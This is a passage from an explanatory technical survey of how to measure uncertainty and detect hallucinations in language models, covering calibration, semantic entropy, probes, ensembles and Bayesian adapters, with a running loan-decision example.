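1. The training documents are a random sample of text that contains only true statements, with at most one relevant fact per document.
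2. The facts are arbitrary, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, so the training data gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true.
3. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
4. The model is calibrated in a special sense: the statements it generates with probability z appear in real text with an average probability of z.

Suppose half of the lunch facts in the training data appear exactly once. By a classic statistical estimate, about half of the lunch facts in new text will then be ones that the training data didn't contain. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly that much probability. It can't tell which of them are true, and almost all are false, so about half of the lunch facts it generates will be hallucinations. More exactly, with a probability of at least 99%,

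hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. With s = 0.5, a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 49% of the time.

The paper's title claims more than its proof supports. Kalai and Vempala themselves say that hallucination is not inevitable, and their bound gives no reason to expect it for arithmetic or for facts that appear many times in the training data. More importantly, the fourth premise concerns how often a model generates a statement, whereas the lender cares whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about strangers' lunches can be perfectly calibrated in the lender's sense and never hallucinate,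 even though it is badly miscalibrated in the premise's sense because that reply is rare in real text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models explains why post-training hasn't taught them to say "I don't know" more often. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, which is always better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used this kind of grading.

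They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9. A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

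The mathematics is correct and agrees with the earlier calculation about rewards. It is harder to establish that benchmark grading is the main reason hallucinations persist, since developers can also reward honesty in training without changing any public test. The proposal also requires the model to have a usable estimate of p. If the model repeats an error with full confidence, as in *The Alignment Paradox*, a penalty won't make it abstain until training also improves the estimate.

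### How people read a confidence indicator

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults who use AI a screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some participants saw no indicator, while others saw sources, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that suggested high or low confidence.

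The indicators had small effects. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the displayed confidence influenced ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, though trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

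The experiment can't show whether a calibrated indicator would help people catch errors, because correct and incorrect answers were equally eligible for a high-confidence label. Participants also judged someone else's question and had nothing at stake. A lender's staff might pay more attention to a figure that had proved reliable on their own cases.

Users would still need to know what a confidence figure meant. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

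## Uncertainty over meanings instead of words

Confidence describes one answer, while entropy (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, as before) measures how widely a model spreads probability over all its possible answers. The lender's classifier gives 0.83 to "decline" and 0.17 to "approve", so its entropy is 0.46 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if the classifier were certain and 0.69 if it gave each label 0.5.

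For a language model, one could treat every distinct reply as a label, but the result is misleading. Suppose the lender samples ten letters about one application, all worded differently. Six decline because of the applicant's debts, three decline because of the short employment record, and one approves. The entropy depends on which letters count as the same:

| Letters count as the same if they share | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
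|---|---|---|
| the exact wording | ten groups of 1 | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| the decision and the reason | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| the decision | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

If the lender groups the ten letters by wording, the model appears as uncertain as ten samples can show, even though nine of the letters give the same decision. The lender should group them by decision to find out whether the refusal is stable, and by both decision and reason to find out whether the model gives a consistent reason.

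Users who can see token probabilities can estimate predictive entropy, the entropy over wordings, by averaging −log p(y | x) over the sampled replies. This estimate depends on the length of the replies. Dividing each reply's −log p(y | x) by its number of tokens corrects for that, but different wordings of the same answer still count as uncertainty.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. The calculation has five steps:

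1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Take the replies in pairs, and use a small entailment model to judge whether each reply follows from the other.
3. Put two replies in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. With text-only access, use each group's share of the samples instead.
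5. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the earlier example about the first US president, three wordings of "George Washington" had a combined probability of 0.60 and "John Adams" had 0.40. The entropy is 1.32 nats over the four wordings and 0.67 nats over the two meanings.

Step 3 requires entailment in both directions because a specific reply can imply a vague one without the reverse being true. "Decline, because the debts are too high" implies "decline", but "decline" does not imply that the debts are too high. The two-way test therefore separates a bare refusal from a refusal with a reason. This is too strict for a lender that cares only about the decision. Such a lender would do better to extract the decision from each letter and count how often each one occurs.

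A small sample can also miss a meaning altogether. If the model approves 10% of the time, ten samples contain no approval 35% of the time, and five samples contain none 59% of the time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested corrections for this. One of them estimates the true number of meanings as

K · N / (N − n₁)

where K is the number of groups in the sample, N the number of replies and n₁ the number of groups with a single reply. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 it gives 3.3. With GPT-5.4, the corrections changed the AUROC by at most 0.025 on any of seven datasets, so unseen meanings were probably not the main problem there.

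### Graded similarity, consistency checks and probes

Grouping treats two replies as either the same or different, even when they are only partly alike. Kernel language entropy, from 2024, keeps the degree of similarity. It puts the similarities between all pairs of replies into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to one, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. For two replies with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Grouping would give an entropy of 0 if its similarity threshold were below 0.8, and 0.69 if it were above.

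Two simpler scores, Deg and EigV, also start from pairwise similarities. If any two replies are either identical or unrelated in meaning, EigV is the number of distinct meanings, and Deg is the chance that two replies drawn at random (with replacement) differ in meaning. For the ten letters grouped by decision and reason, EigV is 3 and Deg is 0.54.

All of these scores describe the question rather than a particular reply. If the lender sent the one letter of approval, its semantic entropy by decision would be 0.33, the same as for any of the refusals. SelfCheckGPT (2023) instead measures how far fresh samples support or contradict the reply that was given, so the approval would score much worse than a refusal. The more recent CoCoA multiplies the reply's average dissimilarity to the samples by a measure of how improbable the reply was.

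Sampling ten letters costs ten times as much as writing one. Probes avoid this cost by using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to its output. A linear probe turns a token's hidden state h into a probability of error,

p = σ(w · h + b)

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and researchers fit w and b to examples of correct and incorrect text. A related type of probe learns to predict semantic entropy from a single reply. Either way, the user needs access to the model's internals.

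*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where in the computation they measure. A language model's attention heads and other components each add to the hidden state, which determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine how often each meaning comes up. Information is lost at every stage. The hidden state doesn't show which component added what, the probabilities don't preserve the hidden state's magnitude, and grouping by meaning discards the wording.

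Liang and colleagues illustrate the order with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Its sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. For an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of one view, so semantic entropy was the better measure. The order limits what a perfect method could extract at each point, but it doesn't guarantee that a real method with access to hidden states will beat one that compares replies.

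### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it were reliably right. Pawar and colleagues measured how often this happens with three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, and with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the dataset.

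Token probabilities sometimes help in these cases. The TopK score adds the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token to the variance, across sampled replies, of the model's average log probability per token. When all samples formed one group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer.

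The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4, leaving out a dataset with only 30 questions. OpenAI's interface returned one candidate per token for this model, so TopK could use only the variance.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Financial texts with easily confused names | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
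| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |

Some of the agreement may be an artefact of the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted each reply into a vector and grouped replies whose cosine similarity passed a threshold of 0.80 to 0.95, instead of using an entailment model. "December 15, 2021" and "December 15, 2022" could easily pass such a threshold, and one of the wrong answers in the finance dataset differed from the right one only in the year. On the cheques, semantic entropy did no better than chance, but von Neumann entropy, computed from the same similarities, reached 0.774, so the replies must have differed in ways that the threshold hid. A lender that extracts incomes from payslips should compare the figures themselves, since a wrong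 digit barely changes the similarity of two sentences.

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. AmbigQA includes a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, and accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives each of these answers equally often has high semantic entropy even though its answers are all correct.

### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

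In a long reply, one false claim can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that methods based on a model's uncertainty catch the first fabrication more easily than later ones, because the model is often uncertain when it writes the first but then continues confidently from its own words.

To test this, Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models write long answers to open-ended factual questions. Claude split the answers into claims and searched the web to decide whether each was supported. For each unsupported claim, an entailment model classified each of 25 sampled answers to the same question as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim's semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over these three outcomes, at most ln 3, or 1.10.

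| Model | Mean for the first fabrication in a run | Mean for those that follow | Number of claims (first / following) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 / 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 / 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 / 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 / 1,448 |

The later fabrications scored 28% to 34% lower, and there were nearly four times as many of them. Differences this big in samples this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

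Chakrabarti calls semantic entropy "blind" to the later fabrications, but the test doesn't establish this because it compares unsupported claims only with one another. If supported claims had even lower semantic entropy, the measure would be useful for detecting both kinds of fabrication. The paper gives no AUROC that would settle this.

The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference. If a model invents an obscure detail that appears in none of the 25 samples, the entailment model would classify every sample as neither supporting nor contradicting it, so the entropy would be 0. A consistency check that counted supporting samples would flag the detail. Later claims in an answer may well be more obscure, so this problem may affect them more.

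The samples all started from the question rather than from the first fabrication, so they can't show that writing one false claim made the model more certain of the next. Next-token entropy is better evidence for that. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the first fabrication, 1.39 at its start and 0.63 afterwards, and the spike halved in less than one token. The model's divergence from Qwen3-14B, a larger model that scored the same text, took 2.8 tokens to halve.

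This suggests using a second model to catch confident errors. Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model to the difference between the log probabilities that the two models gave each token. The fitted state with the largest differences separated unsupported text from supported text with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. In another experiment, a larger model ran alongside the one writing the answer, and a program reduced the probability of tokens where the gap between the two was unusual. For Qwen3-8B, the best of several settings, chosen after the results were in, lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer from 35% to 13%. A lender with access to a stronger model could also simply use it to write the letter.

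### Probes on long answers

The strongest results on long answers come from probes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and training small added components throughout the model raised this to 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored 0.71.

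The probes had the advantage of labelled training data, but Claude produced the labels using web search, and some are wrong. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the same labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Probes trained on long answers worked well on both long and short ones, but training only on short answers didn't give good results on long ones.

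Probes trained on one model could also detect fabrications in text written by other models. This makes them more useful, but it makes it less clear that they measure a model's own uncertainty. They may partly have learned which kinds of detail are often false, such as exact dates in the lives of little-known people. Obeso and colleagues don't report how well the probes detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, which are the errors that matter most here.

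### Length and the definition of a correct answer

To evaluate any of these methods, researchers need to know which answers are correct. Some require an exact match with a reference answer, while others accept any answer with the same meaning. Liang and colleagues, citing Santilli and colleagues (2025) among others, complain that papers often don't state their criterion and then compare results based on different ones.

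Answer length can bias the evaluation of an uncertainty score. Suppose a question asks where an applicant's employer is based, and the reference answer is "Leeds". One model replies "Leeds" and another replies "The applicant's employer is based in Leeds". If correctness is judged by word-overlap F1, the first reply scores 1 and the second 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 marks the second as wrong. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the second reply is also less probable, with a −log p of 0.74 against 0.11. An uncertainty score based on this probability would appear to have caught an error, though both replies are right, because the score and the F1 criterion both penalize the longer reply.

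Pawar and colleagues found a related problem on SQuAD, where correct answers are short phrases from a passage. Features that describe how a reply develops, including its length, were best at separating right answers from wrong ones in 22 of 23 settings, and length was the strongest of these features. Pawar and colleagues warn that this may reflect the format of the task. A simple safeguard is to rank the answers by length alone and check how much a proposed method improves on that ranking.

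Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals and doubtful cases. In a benchmark described below, GPT-4o-mini labels the answers, and the researchers leave out those in which the model abstains. Obeso and colleagues count a detail as fabricated if the web search finds too little information to confirm it. Numbers from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

### The comparisons of 2026

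*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 16 methods on 17 datasets that cover question answering, summaries, maths, code and software tool use. Every method worked from the same replies, and those that need samples used the same five. The table gives the average AUROC of seven of the methods on the eight question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
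|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe trained on labelled answers) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (probe trained without such labels) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
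| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A probe ranked first for every model, but trained probes had the advantage of learning from 60% of each dataset. The lender would need hundreds of past letters with reliable labels to match that. Access to hidden states was not enough by itself. For Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use them averaged 0.659, against 0.665 for methods that use probabilities and 0.661 for methods that use only text.

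Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly. Using the same five samples, SelfCheckGPT beat it with all four models, perhaps because the benchmark tests predictions of whether one particular reply is right, and semantic entropy gives every reply to a question the same score. On maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Replies to these problems included full working, and a two-way entailment test may separate two solutions that reach the same number by different steps.

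Ou and colleagues reached a different ranking. They tested 21 methods on trivia, school maths and programming, with four small Qwen3 and Llama models and DeepSeek-V3. When the models answered without written reasoning, Deg and EigV had the best average rank across seven measures, several of which assess calibration. On trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, Deg and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.70, but Deg's calibration error was 0.50 and semantic entropy's was 0.66. Neither score is meant as a probability, so the lead in average rank is weak evidence of which method is better at picking out wrong answers. On programming problems with the same model, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.64 and Deg had 0.55.

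The closed models in the study by Pawar and colleagues are closer to what a lender might rent. Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, a classifier trained on both token probabilities and semantic measures came first or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and a purely semantic score in one. But on every dataset, the top method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method.

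*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) even found higher semantic entropy for correct answers than for wrong ones, in a study of 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Error rates differed 37-fold between the three subject areas, so pooling the areas could produce this reversal if the area with the most errors also had the answers that varied least in meaning.

None of these rankings is a safe guide for a new task, so the lender should test two or three affordable methods on its own past cases. One of them should be a consistency check on the letter, which needs no training data and no access to the model beyond its text output.

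### Models that don't write from left to right

Unlike the models discussed so far, most diffusion language models start from a row of masks, predict all the missing tokens in a block at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat until no masks remain. The probability of a reply is therefore not a product of next-token probabilities, and most methods based on that product do badly. Sampling many replies still works, but it loses the speed that makes these models attractive.

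Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, looked for substitutes in the drafts that such a model produces along the way. If ỹₜ is the model's best guess at the whole text at step t, y is the final reply and D measures how much two texts differ in meaning, their score is

u = (1/T) · Σ D(ỹₜ, y)

where T is the number of steps. If D is 1 for opposite decisions and 0 otherwise, a letter that reads "approve" in two of its four drafts and ends as "decline" scores 0.5. They also recorded how probable each token was at the moment the model fixed it. Multiplying the two measures gives a diffusion version of CoCoA.

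Tests of four models on eight datasets measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers improved the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. For the model LLaDA-1.5, average token probability scored 0.09, semantic entropy 0.19 and kernel language entropy 0.36. Token probabilities taken when the model fixed each token scored 0.33 with no extra samples. The diffusion version of CoCoA came close to the best sampling methods with about a hundredth of their additional computing time.

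Vazhentsev and colleagues also prove that, for a perfectly calibrated model and a perfect measure of meaning, the average of u can't exceed the model's training loss. This result links changing drafts to text that is hard to predict in general, but it doesn't show that a particular reply with changing drafts is more likely to be wrong. The evidence for the score therefore comes from the experiments.

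Comparing drafts doesn't help when the reply is very short. LLaDA-1.5 answered multiple-choice questions in a single step, so there were no earlier drafts to compare, and the draft score fell to −0.05. On the same questions, the probability of the fixed token scored 0.47 and kernel language entropy scored 0.43. A lender that wants only "approve" or "decline" from such a model should use the probability of that word if the provider reveals it, and otherwise sample the decision several times.

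## Uncertainty about the model and uncertainty in the question

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, but not why. Suppose the lender's model declines an application in half of its replies and approves it in the other half. The application may list an income of $4,000 without specifying whether that is monthly or yearly. Or the application may be clear, and the model may never have learned how to treat income from self-employment. The lender can resolve the missing period by asking the applicant, but to resolve the model's lack of knowledge, it has to supply its lending policy or use a better model.

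Researchers attribute aleatoric uncertainty to randomness or ambiguity in the question or data, and epistemic uncertainty to what the model has not learned. In the textbook account, more training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two needs several models that all fit the training data. Let p(y | x, θ) be the prediction for input x of a model with weights θ, and let E be the average over the models. Then

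H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between the output and the weights, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much one would learn about the output from knowing which weights to use, and it is zero if all the models make the same prediction.

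The table illustrates this with two models. It shows the split, in nats, for three pairs of probabilities that the models might give to "decline".

| Probabilities of "decline" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so the total uncertainty can't distinguish them. Only the individual models' predictions show whether the models are sure but disagree, or are both unsure.

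A lender with a single checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights, can't measure disagreement between models. The average prediction is that model's own prediction, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy counts as aleatoric, even if the model is guessing about a kind of loan that never appeared in its training data. Sampling more letters doesn't help, because they all come from the same weights.

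### How classifiers get several models

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, a distribution over the model's weights, and uses data to update it to a posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is given that data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so researchers approximate it.

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and treats the results as samples of plausible weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep it on when the network makes predictions. Each run then uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions is used in place of the disagreement among an ensemble's networks.

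The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is nearly flat. If λ is the curvature of the average loss in some direction and σ₀² is the variance of the prior, the variance of the weights in that direction is

variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²)

For numerical predictions, β is normally N/σ², the number of training examples divided by the variance of the noise in the data.

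The one-weight model of administration costs from the discussion of influence functions can serve as an example. It had four past loans, a best weight of 2 and a curvature of 2.5. Using its average squared error, also 2.5, as σ² gives a β of 1.6. With a very broad prior, the weight has a variance of 1/(1.6 × 2.5) = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted cost for a loan of size 3 is then 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 copies of each loan, that standard deviation would shrink to 0.15, because the weight would be known more precisely.

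### Distributions over small adapters

A deep ensemble of foundation models would require repeating the pretraining for each member, and the full Laplace approximation needs the same Hessian as influence functions, which is too large to handle. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Most researchers therefore keep the pretrained weights fixed and vary only a small set of parameters added to them.

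The usual addition is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. For a layer with a weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices, A and B, and computes

h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ stays fixed. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536 at rank 8. One can train several adapters or describe one adapter's plausible values with a distribution.

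Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare the main methods within one piece of software:

- A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters from different random seeds, which multiplies the cost of training and storage.
- Laplace-LoRA fits the Laplace approximation around a finished adapter.
- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every number in A during fine-tuning.
- ScalaBL does the same in a space with only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank, so it adds fewer parameters.
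- TFB adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

These methods address a real problem: ordinary fine-tuning can make a model far more confident without making it much more accurate. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way on maths problems with diagrams, its accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the average −log p of the correct answer rose from 1.7 to 4.8. This means that the typical probability the model assigned to the correct answer fell from 17% to less than 1%.

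It is less clear that a distribution over adapters is the best remedy. On the multiple-choice tests that most earlier papers used, Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often competitive, although it adjusts only one number. They point out that fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy on many of these tests (from 91.2% to 91.8% on one set of science questions), so the Bayesian methods mostly act as a computationally heavy form of calibration there. On another test, the differences between methods disappeared as the training set grew. The sampling methods also averaged ten samples, which takes about ten runs of the model per answer, while temperature scaling needs one.

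Newer versions aim to use fewer resources. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report calibration errors 84% lower in the best case for models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, with training that takes about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns only which of the adapter's components should be active, instead of a distribution over all its parameters, and *BaRA* (2026) lets the rank depend on the input. A lender that fine-tunes its own model should first check how much temperature scaling improves calibration.

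Even when calibration improves, disagreement between adapters may not show where a model lacks knowledge. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters from different seeds and measured the semantic entropy of their answers to trivia questions. It predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama 3 8B and 0.498 for Gemma 3 27B. Sampling five answers from one model did much better, at 0.731 and 0.636. Because the adapters were trained on the same examples, they may have given the same answer nearly every time, right or wrong.

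### What a shared pretraining run hides

Most of what a language model has learned is in the pretrained weights, which all the adapters share. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement this sharing removes. They trained families of small models that predict text byte by byte. Some models were independent from the start. Others shared a first stretch of training and then continued separately, with the remaining data in different orders. If b is the length of the shared stretch and T the length of the whole run, the share of the disagreement that is lost is roughly

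0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

Models that split halfway through training keep about 37% of the disagreement between independent models, and models that split for only the last tenth keep about 18%. The formula implies that fully trained branches that split after 125 of 200 units of training keep about 30%. Pairs of LoRA adapters from the same checkpoint had two to four times less disagreement than that, so they kept very roughly 8% to 15%. An adapter method can therefore give a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty mainly because its members have so much in common.

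Even fully independent models share some errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express this with the loss. For a calibrated model, they identify epistemic uncertainty with reducible loss, which is the part above the level E that even a perfect predictor would have. Its average over the members of an ensemble splits into two parts:

average loss − E = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

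The pooled loss is the loss of the members' combined prediction. The first bracket shows up as disagreement between the members, and the second is error that pooling can't remove. Suppose the right decision is certain, so that E is 0, and two members give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average loss is 0.916. Their averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and the difference of 0.223 shows up as disagreement. If both members give the right decision a probability of 0.2, their average loss is 1.609, but none of it shows up because they agree.

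Agreement between models is therefore unreliable evidence of knowledge, but this problem appears to shrink as models grow. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce disagreement by about 24% and the hidden error by about 47%. Disagreement therefore reflects a growing share of what the models have not learned. The size of that share depends on E, which nobody knows exactly.

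A lender can't retrain a rented model, but it can rent models from several companies. *Uncovering Confident Failures* compares answers from a few language models of similar size. It measures epistemic uncertainty as how much more the answers differ between models than among samples from one model. This method needs only the models' text output, and models from separate companies share less training than adapters do, though they may still have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

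### Edeling and Coveney's method

In October 2026, Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, proposed a way to apply the Laplace approximation to all of a network's weights instead of an adapter. It has five steps:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Find the few directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. An algorithm called Lanczos does this by repeatedly multiplying the curvature matrix by a vector, without ever storing the matrix.
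3. Give each direction a variance with the Laplace formula, but set β to 1/σ² instead of N/σ².
4. Draw random weights from this distribution, run the network with each draw, and use the spread of the outputs as an interval.
5. Add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of held-out measurements.

The change to β in step 3 matters most. In the administration-cost example, it gives the prediction a standard deviation of 3, whether the lender has four loans or 400. With the usual β, the variance in the sharpest directions shrinks as data accumulate, so the method has to add many flatter directions to make the intervals wide enough. On a simple curve with 1,000 data points, the usual version needed 43 directions and its predictions deteriorated, while the new version needed two. On a concrete-strength dataset, using a network with about a million weights, the new version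 reached the 90% target with three directions, while the usual version covered about 60% of the measurements with 50 directions.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the intervals come from varying the weights but are judged by whether they contain noisy measurements. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, so a correct interval for it alone should become too narrow to contain the noise. If a method's intervals stay just as wide with 20 times as much data, they may predict the range of new measurements well, but they no longer measure only what the network has yet to learn.

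The test closest to a language model used a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With its original weights, the network produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 strings. Varying the weights in one, two and three directions with the new β lowered the number to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435, respectively. With the usual β, the number was above 8,700. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a study of how sensitive the output is to the weights, and they did not expect it to improve predictions that were already reasonably calibrated. The test also shows a difficulty with generated text, because small changes to the weights can add up over a long string and ruin it.

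The distribution is also local: it describes weights near one trained solution and leaves out the other solutions that independent training runs would reach. Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Roger Highfield, a science writer who has written with Coveney, notes in *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

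### Varying the question instead of the weights

Users without the weights can still change the input. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of a question, C, add each one to the question and collect answers. They then split the entropy as before, with clarifications in place of weights:

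H(E[p(y | x, C)]) = E[H(p(y | x, C))] + I(y; C)

The arithmetic is the same, but mutual information now measures uncertainty in the question rather than in the model. In the application with an income of $4,000, the model might always approve when the figure is specified as monthly and always decline when it is specified as yearly. The mutual information is then 0.69, and the uncertainty comes from the question. If the model instead gives each decision a probability of 0.5 under both readings, clarification changes nothing and the uncertainty comes from the model.

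Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA that people had labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. The mutual information identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.536 for an imitation of a deep ensemble, which varied the worked examples in the prompt and used the aleatoric term of the usual decomposition. When human-written clarifications replaced GPT-4's, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the weak point was generating the right clarifications. A model that hasn't learned that lenders treat monthly and yearly figures differently may never suggest the clarification that matters.

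The remaining entropy is a poor measure of the model's ignorance, though. Hou and colleagues note that calling it epistemic uncertainty departs from the traditional definition. The entropy also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

Taparia and colleagues also varied the input, but used paraphrases that keep the meaning. Disagreement among the answers predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.705 for Llama and 0.761 for Gemma. They call this measure "input ambiguity", which is misleading. A faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, and a clear question can get different answers if the model is sensitive to wording.

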